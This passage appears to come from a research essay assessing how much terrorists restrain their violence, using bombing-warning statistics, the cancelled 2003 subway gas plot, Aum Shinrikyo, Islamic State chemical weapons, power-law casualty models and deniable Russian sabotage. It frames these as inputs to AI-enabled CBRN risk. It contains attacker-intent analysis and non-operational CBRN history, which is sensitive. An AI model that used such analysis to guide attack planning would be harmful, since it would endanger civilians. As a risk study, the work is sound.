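Peru offers a clearer case. The Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement (MRTA) and Shining Path were both Marxist groups that wanted to overthrow the government, and both bombed similar targets in Lima, but only the MRTA gave warnings. It warned the people in danger directly and did not involve the police, so the warnings weren't meant to tie up the government. The MRTA was trying to win over people in the cities. Shining Path drew most of its support from the countryside, and Brown argues that killing civilians in Lima did little to hurt its standing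 with its own supporters.

Brown similarly compared ETA with the Tamil Tigers, which both wanted a separate state for an ethnic minority. The Tigers gave no warnings. They controlled territory where they could tax and conscript people, and for a time Indian intelligence agents trained and equipped them. ETA depended much more on Basques continuing to see its violence as legitimate.

To check whether this pattern held more widely, Brown took 8,413 bombings of civilian targets between 1970 and 2012 by 37 groups, each of which had carried out at least a hundred. Research assistants searched news archives and other records for evidence of a warning, and could reach a verdict on 4,670 of them. The statistical models used 3,223 attacks. The fullest model, which also took account of the type of target and left out attacks on unknown or miscellaneous ones, used 3,152. Converting its coefficients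 into odds (the chance of a warning divided by the chance of no warning) gives these effects:

| Characteristic | Change in the odds of a warning | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A territorial stronghold or a foreign state sponsor | 60% lower for each | Strong (significant at the 1% level) |
| Aim of taking over or dissolving the state | 56% lower | Weak (10% level) |
| Religious motive, which in this sample always meant Islam | 7% higher | Indistinguishable from no effect |
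| Suicide attack | 60% lower | Weak (10% level) |
| Attack in Europe | About 11 times higher | Strong (1% level) |

A group that would otherwise have warned before 20% of its bombings would warn before about 9% after gaining a stronghold. Brown calls groups that want to take over or dissolve the state "maximalist", which describes their political goals, not how many people they want to kill. The African National Congress counts as maximalist because it wanted to end the apartheid system.

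Differences in outside support, aims and targets don't explain why European bombings came with so many more warnings, which is a problem for the theory. Groups fighting more abusive governments seemed less likely to warn, but this pattern disappeared once the model controlled for Europe.

In *Correlates of Warning* (2020), Brown extended the analysis to 12,235 bombings by 131 groups. Warnings were most common when groups fought democracies and when they had no stronghold. Religion again did not predict warnings. Democracy may partly explain why Europe looked so unusual in the dissertation.

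The data are better evidence of which groups give warnings than of how often attackers in general want to spare people, and they don't show what share of all attackers are restrained. Brown excluded bombings of empty buildings, where nobody needs a warning, and bombings that failed, some of which may have failed because the police acted on a warning. The coders also recorded an attack as having no warning if news reports described the bombing but didn't mention one.

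Warnings have also become a less useful guide to recent violence. Erin Miller, who managed the Global Terrorism Database, told The New York Times that attacks in the 1970s and 1980s were more often symbolic, with terrorists calling ahead. The newspaper suggested that this pattern was changing. A modern attacker who gives no warning may be a maximizing attacker, but may also be using a gun or a vehicle, for which a warning makes little sense.

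### How other evidence compares

Evidence of restraint is useful if failure would be unlikely to produce it. Accurate warnings meet this test best. The ranking below is a judgement about typical cases, and a very good document could easily outweigh a doubtful warning.

| Evidence of restraint, strongest first | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| An accurate warning before a bomb that works | A plan to disrupt a city or ambush the police |
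| A proven capability that the group leaves unused | Fear of retaliation, or saving the weapon for later |
| Punishment of members who went too far | Anger at disobedience, or a show for supporters |
| Private documents calling for fewer deaths | Leaders whom the attackers ignore, or excuses for weakness |
| Fewer deaths after a public backlash | Arrests, informers and splits during the same period |
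| Attacks at night or on empty buildings | Fewer guards and witnesses |

Unused capability ranks high as a sign of restraint only if there is good evidence that the weapon would have worked and that the group had a chance to use it. The Real IRA after Omagh is a doubtful case, both of unused capability and of restraint in response to public anger, because arrests and informers may have limited what it could do.

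Punishing a member who causes harm is better evidence of deliberate restraint than a public apology, because the group gives up that member's loyalty or labour. The Animal Liberation Front's supporters accepted such a loss when they withheld their money after the 1995 pub attack. But groups also punish members for acting without permission, so the evidence is strongest when the group says it is punishing the member for the harm itself.

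Documents can explain motives, but it matters who wrote them and for whom. *Calibrated Killing* (Mihell-Hale, 2024) compared the casualties, targets and weapons of ten groups with what the groups wrote about their campaigns. It covered two groups for each of five strategies: wrecking peace talks, outdoing rival groups, wearing down an enemy, provoking a government into overreacting, and controlling a population. It concluded that strategy influenced the kind of violence the groups used, and that groups very often do not want mass casualties.

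This is good evidence that some low death tolls are deliberate, but the groups were chosen as typical examples of each strategy, so they can't be used to estimate how common restraint is. Killing more people can also serve a strategy. Mihell-Hale describes the September 11 attacks as a calculated act in pursuit of political goals, and the same is true of many other attacks by people who wanted a high death toll.

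Target choice is the hardest of these signs to interpret. A group may choose an empty building to spare people or because it is unguarded. Mihell-Hale suggests that a group can attack a well-defended target to prove its ability without killing many people. But if such an attack kills only a few people, an outsider might reasonably conclude that the defenses prevented more deaths.

### The cancelled attack on the New York subway

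In 2006 the journalist Ron Suskind reported that al-Qaeda had planned to release poison gas in the New York subway in 2003. According to Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, an excerpt from his book, an informant told American intelligence that Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, had called off the attack 45 days before it was due. The informant said the attackers had already visited the city, but didn't know why al-Zawahiri had stopped them.

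Nobody has established that al-Qaeda could have carried out this attack. If it could have, calling the attack off would be strong evidence of restraint. Top al-Qaeda leaders did discuss the plot, but ABC News' *Questions Surround Alleged al Qaeda Cyanide Plot* cited law enforcement sources who said there was no evidence of a team in the United States ready to carry it out. The FBI declined to confirm Suskind's account, while a New York police spokesman said the force had known about the plot and taken precautions, as The Jerusalem Post's *Al-Qaida called off NYC gas attack* reported. *The Chemical Threat to Subways* (2006), an analysis from the risk intelligence company RANE, also questioned whether the threat was credible.

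Officials disagreed about the weapon too. According to RFE/RL's account of the book, American officials believed that an attack could kill 3,000 people, a third of them in the panic. But an official quoted in The Independent thought the attackers would be lucky to kill everybody in one carriage. *The Mubtakkar of Death*, a short post from the Federation of American Scientists, reported that a chemist had asked why nobody had seen the device since if it was so easy to make.

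Even if the plot was as advanced as Suskind says, its cancellation has several possible explanations. Suskind reports that Vice President Dick Cheney considered whether American pressure on al-Qaeda had made the attack too difficult, or whether al-Zawahiri had thought it too small to follow September 11. President George W. Bush worried that al-Zawahiri was protecting a bigger operation. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, later wrote that al-Zawahiri had said "we have something better in mind".

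Al-Zawahiri could also have feared that the deaths would damage al-Qaeda's cause. He made that argument about killing Muslims in Iraq two years later, but there is no sign that he applied it to New York. If Tenet's account is right, al-Zawahiri cancelled an attack because he wanted a better one, which is close to the opposite of restraint. The evidence is too thin to say confidently whether he did so or whether there was never a workable attack to cancel.

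The plot wouldn't appear in the Global Terrorism Database under any of these explanations, because nobody attempted it. An analyst counting deaths from al-Qaeda's attacks would miss the decision.

### Why are CBRN attacks rare?

The same uncertainty affects the larger record of CBRN terrorism. Researchers still explain the small number of attacks with the two reasons Jenkins gave in the 1970s, technical difficulty and terrorists' preference for attention over deaths. Few attacks would be expected in either case.

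Past attempts to obtain weapons provide direct evidence that difficulty matters. Righetti reports that a database of CBRN activity by violent groups and individuals contains 581 attempts to obtain a weapon, of which 263 succeeded. Only 26 of the 130 attempts to obtain biological agents succeeded (20%), compared with about 53% of the other attempts. These rates are probably too high, since successful attempts are easier to notice than failed ones. An attacker who obtains an agent also still has much to do before they can kill large numbers of people with it.

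Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, tried several times to make biological weapons before turning to the nerve agent sarin. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 12 people, according to ABC News. The sect kept looking for a weapon that worked, so its failed biological attempts are not evidence of restraint.

However, the success rates cover only people who tried. They exclude groups that considered such weapons and rejected them, or never considered them. A group might make no attempt, and so leave nothing to record, because it fears losing supporters or because it sees the difficulty and buys explosives instead.

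A group's choice of weapon can be ambiguous evidence of restraint. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, neither of which spreads from person to person, and takes this as evidence that they worried about killing their own people in an epidemic. That is plausible, since a contagious disease is hard to keep away from supporters. But Righetti also describes viruses as more delicate to handle than the bacteria that Aum Shinrikyo failed to weaponize, so the groups could have avoided contagious agents because they were too difficult to work with.

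A group may also hold back because it is wary of new methods. Righetti points out that al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for September 11 because of its scale and complexity. They weren't objecting to the number of deaths, and they later approved the plan. A group that avoids biological weapons for this reason might change its mind after seeing someone else succeed with them.

More than one reason can hold a group back at once. Members who believe they could never build a biological weapon do not need to decide whether they would use one, so they may leave no letters arguing about it and punish nobody for trying to build one. Any political objections they have remain untested as long as the technical obstacle stands.

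AI assistance could remove a technical obstacle to an attack, but it would not by itself remove a political reason to hold back. If al-Zawahiri cancelled the subway attack because the device was too weak, help building a stronger one would have removed his reason to cancel, but if he was afraid of losing support, a deadlier device would have given him more reason to cancel.

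## Who seeks mass death, and when does restraint break down?

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, once tried to win public support. In 1990 it spent millions of dollars campaigning for seats in Japan's parliament but received very few votes. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek thinks this defeat turned the sect towards mass killing. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, had predicted an apocalypse since 1985. He first taught that he and his followers could prevent it, then that it was inevitable but his followers would survive. After the election, he decided that the sect should bring it about.

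A group with that aim has no political reason to limit deaths. Bleek found little sign of moral inhibitions either. The sect's violence began after a member drowned by accident in 1988 and Asahara had the body burned in secret. Members then killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer, his wife and their one-year-old son. About a dozen leaders carried out the attacks themselves. Each crime made the next one easier. It also made quitting harder, because they could all go to prison for what they had already done.

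Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. In a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the journalist Peter Bergen puts its funds at hundreds of millions of dollars. A former doctoral student in virology ran its biological weapons work. Even so, when the sect sprayed what it hoped were biological agents around Tokyo in 1990 and 1993, it apparently harmed nobody. The sarin attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. ABC News reports 12 deaths.

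Aum was limited mostly by its lack of skill. Much of what is known about its biological work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and letters with the sect's former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, blames both the difficulty of the task and the sect's bungling, and points out that if the sect had cleared the first obstacle, several others would probably have stopped it. Fear of the police also held the sect back for a while. When police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the sect expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, but it started again in 1992.

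Aum was therefore a maximizing attacker that lacked capability. As Bleek warns, it is also a single, very strange case, so it shows that such groups exist but not that they are common.

### The Islamic State's chemical weapons

The Islamic State had advantages that Aum lacked. At its height it had some 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, whom it could tax. It occupied the University of Mosul in June 2014 and took the university's money, according to UNITAD, the United Nations team that investigated the group's crimes. UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use* reports, based on the group's payroll records, that more than 1,000 combatants worked on producing chemical weapons. The Islamic State also advertised for scientists and drew recruits from as far away as the United States.

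Islamic State used chemical weapons repeatedly. *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (Strack, 2017) records a peak of eight attacks in April 2016. UN investigators identified more than 3,000 victims, according to the American Society of International Law, but that figure is not a count of deaths. Bergen describes the group's mustard gas as much weaker than the gas armies used in the First World War. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, had detonated chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. According to the CIA officer who led operations against the bombers, the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not.

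Poor quality and military defeat limited the programme, and neither was a choice to do less harm. Strack notes that the group apparently gave up production after losing Mosul in July 2017.

It's less clear that the group wanted its chemical weapons to cause mass death. In one well-documented case, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found reasonable grounds to believe that Islamic State units fired sulfur mustard at the Syrian town of Marea on 1 September 2015 while trying to capture it (OPCW 2024). Eleven people showed symptoms (Rozei 2024, *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria*). The group seems to have been using whatever weapons it had to win a battle. Its chemical weapons programme is strong evidence that it would use a forbidden weapon, but weaker evidence about how many people it wanted to kill.

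The group's supporters have killed many more people at once with simpler means. In March 2024, four gunmen attacked a concert hall outside Moscow, shooting for about 20 minutes. Russian authorities counted 143 dead, and the Islamic State's branch in Khorasan claimed the attack.

### Attackers who answer to nobody

Most of the internal brakes described earlier depend on other people: supporters who might leave, sponsors who might stop paying or comrades who might object. A lone attacker may have none of these. Kallenborn, Ackerman and Tinsley, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, use the term "rampage terrorism" for attacks in which the attacker is physically present and keeps harming whoever is available until someone stops him or he chooses to stop. Such an attack needs little money, planning or organization. The man who killed 86 people with a vehicle in Nice in 2016 appears to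 have adopted his beliefs and planned the attack within a few weeks.

Some lone attackers have wanted deadlier weapons. Anders Behring Breivik, who bombed Oslo and then shot dozens of people at a youth camp in 2011, advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, though Bleek reports no evidence that he obtained any. A person like Breivik would have to overcome the technical obstacles alone, but he would also have no fellow members to talk him out of it for the sake of a movement.

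Bergen compares two attacks to show that simple weapons can be deadlier than advanced ones. In 2016, a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, and the FBI concluded that their sender was Bruce Ivins, one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers. The comparison is fair only if both men were trying to kill as many people as they could. Ivins sent his letters to journalists and members of Congress, so the death toll doesn't show how many people someone with his skills could have killed if he had wanted thousands of deaths.

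Some limits can still apply to attackers who act alone. In 1984 a Canadian soldier, Denis Lortie, stormed Quebec's parliament intending to kill its members and shot several staff. The sergeant-at-arms, René Jalbert, talked to him until he surrendered.

The FBI has a newer category for attackers who seem to have no constituency. In a May statement to a Senate subcommittee, FBI director Kash Patel named "nihilistic violent extremists" and anarchists as the greatest domestic extremist threat (*Statement of Kash Patel*, 2026). He defined the nihilists' goals as coming mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a wish to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos and destruction. On 18 November, the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told a House committee that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases of this kind and that cases had risen by about 85% this year, according to IANS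 (2026).

These figures count investigations, not attacks, and are hard to compare with earlier ones. If pending cases rose by 85%, there were about 800 when the year began. Yet NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025) cites an FBI figure of more than 350 investigations in December 2025. That smaller number may cover mainly one network, 764, since Klippenstein's *Pre-Teen Terrorists* gives a figure of at least 350 for 764 alone.

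The activity in these networks is often far from mass killing. Members of 764 befriend vulnerable people online, mostly children, and blackmail them into increasingly harmful acts. The FBI cautions that some participants want sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging. Klippenstein objects that the category stretches the word "terrorism", which normally implies a political motive.

Attacks and plots are a better guide to the danger. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) attributes 16 incidents (22%) to subcultures of nihilistic violence, the largest identifiable type, ahead of Islamic State supporters with six. The motive was unknown or unclear in about half of all the incidents, so a few more facts could change the ranking. Someone who hates society in general has no group that he wants to spare, which removes an important limit. Neither set of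 figures measures how many of these attackers want thousands of deaths rather than a handful and some notoriety.

### Does ideology predict a wish for mass death?

An ideology can permit mass killing without making anyone want it. In May 2003 a Saudi cleric, Nasir bin Hamd al-Fahd, issued a religious ruling permitting the use of weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians. The ruling removed a possible objection but didn't give any particular group a reason to carry out such an attack. Osama bin Laden, who was probably bluffing when he claimed to have such weapons, had described them in 2001 as a deterrent, to use if America used them first.

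In *How the "Internal Brakes" on Violent Escalation Work and Fail* (2021), Busher, Holbrook and Macklin observe that some jihadists limited violence using much the same theology that others used to justify mass casualties. British Islamic State sympathizers on the messaging service Telegram were uneasy about declaring other Muslims unbelievers, and some recoiled when Islamic State murdered Alan Henning, a British aid worker. They still planned an attack, but focused on the police and armed forces. Brown's finding that religious groups were about as likely as others to give bomb warnings also suggests that religious belief can be compatible with restraint.

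Aum seems to be the strongest example of ideology predicting a wish for mass death, because its final doctrine made the destruction itself desirable. But Asahara preached about the apocalypse for years before trying to cause one. In 1986 Aum was a peaceful yoga group that already believed the world would end, so an analyst could not have predicted the later violence from that belief alone. The analyst also needed to know whether members thought they had to bring the end about, and that changed within a few years.

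On this evidence, a group's ideology predicts fairly well whom it is willing to kill, but poorly how many deaths it wants. The exceptions are doctrines in which the deaths themselves achieve the goal. Even then, individual believers may hesitate to kill. Busher and colleagues cite research on American white supremacists by Simi and Windisch, who found that extremists "struggle with the idea of taking another person's life".

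### How restraint fails

Many rules against violence include conditions under which they no longer apply. Leaders often say that greater violence would be right in self-defence or as a last resort, but that the time has not come. According to Busher and colleagues, this appeals to leaders because it keeps militants in the group, protects the leader from looking weak and leaves a threat to bargain with. But it also lets anyone announce later that the time has come. Al-Muhajiroun, a British group that had long avoided direct links with terrorism, embraced the greater violence of the Islamic State after that group declared a caliphate in 2014.

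When a group splits, its more violent members can lose the cautious colleagues who restrained them. When the British National Party turned to elections, its leaders banned members from belonging to the gang Combat 18, but the gang became more violent as the moderates lost influence over it. The Real IRA likewise left behind the people most committed to a ceasefire when it broke from the Provisional IRA, and it bombed Omagh a year later.

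Killing or arresting leaders may have a similar effect if those leaders wanted restraint and could enforce it. In 2005 al-Qaeda's commanders urged al-Zarqawi to kill fewer Muslims. Removing them would not have made him more restrained, but they had little success anyway. By contrast, Asahara's followers would probably have killed fewer people without him.

Repression can also weaken the case for restraint. In the early 1980s, some British animal liberation activists replaced secret raids on laboratories with mass daylight invasions, which involved less damage and theft. Police made mass arrests, courts imposed heavy sentences, and the movement swung back towards secret raids. Moderates find it harder to defend the less violent tactic if it is punished more heavily. Hostility between rivals can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Hunt saboteurs who feared assault came in larger numbers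 for protection, and earlier fights gave them a reason for revenge. At calmer hunts, saboteurs and hunt supporters sometimes drank in the same pubs.

The effect of competition between groups is less predictable. A group may escalate to attract recruits and money from a more violent rival, which scholars call outbidding. But when the Islamic State began to overshadow al-Qaeda, al-Qaeda's leaders put more emphasis on the moral limits of violence to set themselves apart. Competition pushes groups to kill more people only if the supporters they are competing for admire such killing.

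Seeing victims as human can stop an attacker even at the last minute, and dehumanization removes that restraint. In 1984 Kerry Noble, a leader of an American far-right group called the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, went to bomb a church in Kansas City because its congregation was gay. He hesitated, looked around and, by his own account, came to see the people as no different from himself. He abandoned the attack. Some would-be Palestinian suicide bombers have also described wanting to back out after they set off. An attacker who uses a weapon from a distance may never reconsider in this way, since he doesn't have to look at the people he is about to kill.

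Restraint can also fail without anyone deciding to abandon it. In June 1987 the Basque separatist group ETA left a car bomb in the car park of the Hipercor supermarket in Barcelona and phoned in warnings. Nobody evacuated the shop before the bomb exploded, and 21 people died. ETA admitted making a serious mistake but blamed the authorities for not acting on its calls.

ETA had put a large bomb under a busy shop, and the shoppers' lives depended on what other people did in the next hour or so. Even a group whose warnings usually work runs a high risk if it keeps doing this. If each evacuation has a 95% chance of working, a group that plants twenty such bombs has a 64% chance that at least one evacuation fails (1 − 0.95²⁰). A warning doesn't cap the number of deaths, and the larger the weapon, the more people a failed warning can kill.

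Brakes can also come too late. Busher and colleagues found that they were especially common just after an attack that had gone too far. Activists condemned the bombs that animal liberationists used in Bristol in 1989 and 1990, and nobody in the movement used that type again. British far-right figures criticized David Copeland's 1999 nail bombings in London, some only because they thought it was the wrong time for armed struggle, and no similar campaign followed. Some of this criticism was probably a way to avoid blame. Even if all of it was sincere and effective, it came after people had been hurt. A movement can recover from a nail bombing and show more restraint afterward, but that restraint would do little about an epidemic that had already started.

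### Why a few attacks cause so many of the deaths

Most deadly terrorist attacks kill only a few people. A small number kill hundreds, and September 11 killed nearly 3,000, almost six times as many as the next largest attack in the records up to 2007. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, argued that the largest attacks are not freaks of a different kind. A single curve, called a power law, describes both them and much smaller attacks:

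p(x) ∝ x^(−α)

Here x is the number of deaths, p(x) is how often attacks of that size occur, and the exponent α sets how quickly attacks become rarer as they get deadlier, so a smaller α means more very large attacks. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimate α at 2.4 ± 0.1 for attacks that killed at least ten people. The share of those attacks that kill at least x people is then (x/10)^(−1.4), so attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about 25 times rarer. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that large attacks are uncommon but never become negligible.

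The formula also gives the share of deaths that the largest attacks cause, which is (x/10)^(−0.4) when α is 2.4:

| Attacks that kill at least | Share of attacks with ten or more deaths | Share of the deaths in those attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 10.5% | 53% |
| 100 people | 4% | 40% |
| 1,000 people | 0.16% | 16% |

These shares come from the fitted curve rather than recorded deaths. The curve has no upper limit, so the shares include attacks larger than any that has happened. They show why the typical attack is a poor guide to total harm. On this curve, half of the attacks with ten or more deaths kill 16 people or fewer, but the average is 35. An analyst could be right about the restraint of 19 out of 20 groups and still badly underestimate how many people will die, so rare maximizing attackers matter a great deal for AI risk.

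Clauset and Woodard estimated how likely an attack the size of September 11 was between 1968 and 2007. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from that period and removed September 11 itself. They then repeatedly drew new samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to the large attacks in each sample, and calculated the chance of at least one attack that big. Their estimate was 11–35%, which makes such an attack unlikely but not extraordinary.

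A simpler calculation shows where such numbers come from. If the exponent α is 2.4, about one in 2,600 attacks that kill at least ten people would kill at least 2,749, the toll the researchers used for September 11. In a thousand such attacks, the chance of at least one that large is 32%. An error of 0.1 in α, which is within the stated margin, would lower that chance to 20% (if α is 2.5) or raise it to 49% (if α is 2.3).

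The curve is not evidence of what the attackers wanted. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) derives an exponent of 2.5, close to the observed one, from a model of how terrorist cells merge and break up. The pattern is also compatible with widespread restraint. Many restrained groups could produce most of the small attacks while a few maximizing groups produce most of the large ones, and a restrained group can produce a large attack by accident, as ETA did.

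Other statisticians have criticized the estimate. The power law fits the data acceptably, but so do two other curves that Clauset and Woodard tried, and they could not tell from the data which was best. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true chance of a catastrophic attack. The method's 90% confidence intervals should have contained that value 90% of the time. They came close in four of six set-ups, but in the other two they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time. In one of those two, the method tended to overestimate how common very large attacks were.

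Cui and colleagues were also wary of assuming that each death toll is an independent draw from an unchanging distribution. Real attackers copy one another and respond to the police. Another comment with the same title (2014) cites research showing that attacks cluster in time, and questions whether history alone can predict rare human acts. A forecast made in 1864 from the historical record would have been that no American president would be assassinated in the next 40 years, but three were.

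## How do attackers behave when they want disruption or deniability?

Death counts say little about attacks whose purpose was something other than killing. Some attackers want disruption, such as stopping trains or closing factories, and others want deniability, so that nobody can confidently blame them. Many also need to protect their legitimacy with supporters or sponsors. The same attacker can want all three, but each aim favours a different kind of attack:

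| Aim | Target | Method | Timing | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | A service that many people or companies need | Whatever stops the service | When an interruption costs the most | Optional, though fear can add to the disruption |
| Deniability | One that several enemies had reason to attack | Often hired helpers whom the sponsor can disown | When other suspects also have a motive | Silence or denial |
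| Legitimacy | One that supporters consider guilty | Selective, sometimes with a warning | When few bystanders are present | A claim that explains the choice of target |

Attackers' goals conflict most sharply over publicity, because a group can't claim credit for an attack and still keep deniability. Disruption can also damage a group's legitimacy, because the people affected may include its own supporters.

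Deniability can also remove a reason for restraint. A group that kills bystanders loses support only if people believe it was responsible. *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (Abrahms and Conrad, 2016) opens with three massacres that nobody claimed: the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires (85 killed), the 2008 attacks in Mumbai (160 killed), and the 2014 stabbings at a railway station in Kunming, China (29 killed).

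Some attackers want their enemy to know who attacked but be unable to prove it. *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, calls this "unclaimed coercion". For example, South Korea accused North Korea of torpedoing one of its warships in 2010, and North Korea denied it. Some scholars think such denials let a state send a threat while limiting the risk of escalation and the consequences of being seen to break international norms. But it is hard to make demands without admitting to the attack meant to back them up.

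### Why do most attacks go unclaimed?

Terrorist groups used to claim most of their attacks. American University's *Terrorists Strategically Avoid Credit for Attacks* (2014) reports that groups claimed 61% of attacks in the 1970s but only 12.4% between 1998 and 2011. Small Wars Journal's *Claimed or Unclaimed* (2026), which uses a different database, puts the share at roughly 8–13% a year from 2018 to 2022. Claims rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, largely because Hamas and Iran-backed armed groups often claimed attacks during the war that followed October 7.

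*Lying About Terrorism* (Kearns, Conlon and Young, 2014) describes four lies that can each serve a group's goals. A group can claim an attack it didn't commit, carry out an attack and blame a rival, blame a rival for an attack that the group didn't commit and the rival may not have committed either, or carry out an attack and say nothing. A weak group might make a false claim to look dangerous or to stop a rival from getting the credit, so a claim doesn't prove responsibility.

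Abrahms and Conrad attribute a group's silence after an attack to conflict between its leaders and its fighters. Leaders tend to know that killing civilians loses the group support. The fighters below them have less experience and may attack civilians to impress their friends or because civilians are easier targets. Leaders can't always stop these attacks, but they usually control the group's public statements, so they can disown an attack afterwards. In 2013, for example, the Taliban's leadership denied attacking a Red Cross office in the Afghan city of Jalalabad and said it did not support such attacks.

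A test of this theory compared the targets of attacks recorded up to 2011. Groups claimed 16.5% of attacks on military and government targets and 11.6% of attacks on civilians. They were 29% less likely to claim an attack on civilians after adjustment for other differences, including the number of deaths and the level of state repression. The gap was larger for the Taliban, which claimed 42% of its attacks on military and government targets and 27% of those on civilians.

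These figures support the idea that leaders avoid blame for killing civilians, but that motive doesn't explain most of the unclaimed attacks. If groups had claimed attacks on civilians as often as attacks on soldiers and officials, about 84% of the attacks in the main sample would still have gone unclaimed, instead of 87%. The figures also can't show whether leaders disapproved of the killings, because a leader who ordered a massacre and regretted the publicity would have the same reason to keep quiet as one whose fighters had disobeyed him. Abrahms and Conrad have other evidence of disapproval, including internal Taliban documents and the group's rules for punishing fighters who harm civilians.

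Staying silent doesn't guarantee deniability. In *When to take credit for terrorism?*, Kearns (2019) studied attacks in 160 countries between 1998 and 2016 and found that about half of the unclaimed ones had still been attributed to a specific group. Groups were more likely to claim attacks on civilians when the death toll was high. Abrahms and Conrad found no such effect, so it remains unclear whether killing many civilians makes a group more or less willing to claim responsibility.

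Rates of claiming responsibility differ much more between groups than between targets. Small Wars Journal reports that anarchists claimed 77% of their attacks from 2021 to 2024, while right-wing extremists claimed 11%. Iran-backed groups claimed 37%, more than jihadist groups did, even though state sponsors are supposed to discourage claims. The Iran-backed groups were fighting openly and wanted to show their resolve, and a sponsor can also want its proxies to publicize their attacks.

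### The Rajneeshee food poisoning

In September 1984, members of a commune that followed the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh deliberately contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella in the nearby small town of The Dalles, Oregon. The attack made 751 people ill and put 45 in hospital, but nobody died.

The commune wanted to win control of the county government in that November's election. Its leaders planned to make many other residents too ill to vote, and the restaurant poisonings were a trial run. They also brought in homeless people from other parts of the country to vote for the commune's candidates. When the county made it harder for newcomers to register, the leaders gave up on the election and did not repeat the poisoning.

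The commune's plan depended on both disruption and deniability. The voters only had to be ill on election day, so a weapon that sickened them was enough. Killing them would have added little and prompted a murder investigation. The commune stayed silent because claiming the attack would have united the remaining voters against it and ruined the plan.

*A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) describes an investigation that compared groups of restaurant customers and employees to find out what had made them ill. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among food handlers. The attack came to light a year later, after the leaders of Rajneesh's commune had fallen out and he had publicly accused his former secretary, Ma Anand Sheela. Until then, a count of biological attacks would have missed this one, and a similar attack by a more united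 group might never be recorded.

The absence of deaths is not evidence of moral restraint. A court later convicted Sheela of attempting to murder the guru's doctor. The attackers also could not control who ate the food, and salmonella sometimes kills, especially small children and the elderly. If each of the 751 illnesses had even a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, the chance of at least one death would have been 53% (1 − 0.999⁷⁵¹).

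### Sabotage in Europe

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have blamed Russia for arson, explosions and other sabotage across the continent. In September, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected accusations of hybrid war.

Researchers disagree about the number of incidents because they count different things. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), an update from two European research organizations, lists 151 from February 2022 to February 2026. In December 2025, Redstall's *Acts of sabotage linked to Russia surge in Europe* reported a similar Associated Press count of 145. The risk firm Dragonfly counts more than 800 up to August 2026, according to Cole's *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (2026). Dragonfly includes incidents that are only "potentially linked" to Russia, and stray military drones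 make up over a third of its 2026 incidents.

The number of attacks seems to be rising on any of these definitions. Jones (2025), in *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, found that attacks nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. In November, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank in London, found that sabotage linked to Russian intelligence rose 16% in the year to September 2026 (reported in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year*, 2026). Arson attacks doubled from 7 to 14, and incidents with explosives rose from 4 to 11.

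Every count misses attacks that nobody could attribute. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, but ICCT attributes only 15 German incidents to Russia over four years. Many of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia. But the better an attacker can deny responsibility, the less of its activity appears in a careful database.

About 95% of the 172 known saboteurs in ICCT's data had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and nearly all acted at least partly for money. Eleven were under 18. Hiring such people gives Russia deniability at low cost, but it was also partly a necessity, because European governments expelled around half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover after the invasion of Ukraine. According to Dragonfly, Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024.

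A sponsor that hires helpers also has less control over how much harm an attack does. The IISS found that unskilled recruits, by far the largest group, may not know what is in a package they carry or what the job is for. A growing number of more skilled recruits use improvised explosives. A sponsor that wants to set fire to an empty warehouse has to rely on a stranger recruited online to check that it is empty.

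Some evidence suggests that the planners wanted people to die. In November 2025, an explosion damaged a railway line in eastern Poland. A train narrowly missed the broken section, and nobody was hurt. ICCT describes the aim as derailing trains, and *Alleged Russia-directed sabotage in Europe risks mass-casualty event, think tank warns* (CP24, 2026) reports that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the explosion was probably meant to destroy a train. French police have arrested four men suspected of planning to assassinate the Russian dissident Vladimir Osechkin. Polish authorities say that Russian military intelligence planned drone attacks with explosives, including during matches at the 2024 European football championship.

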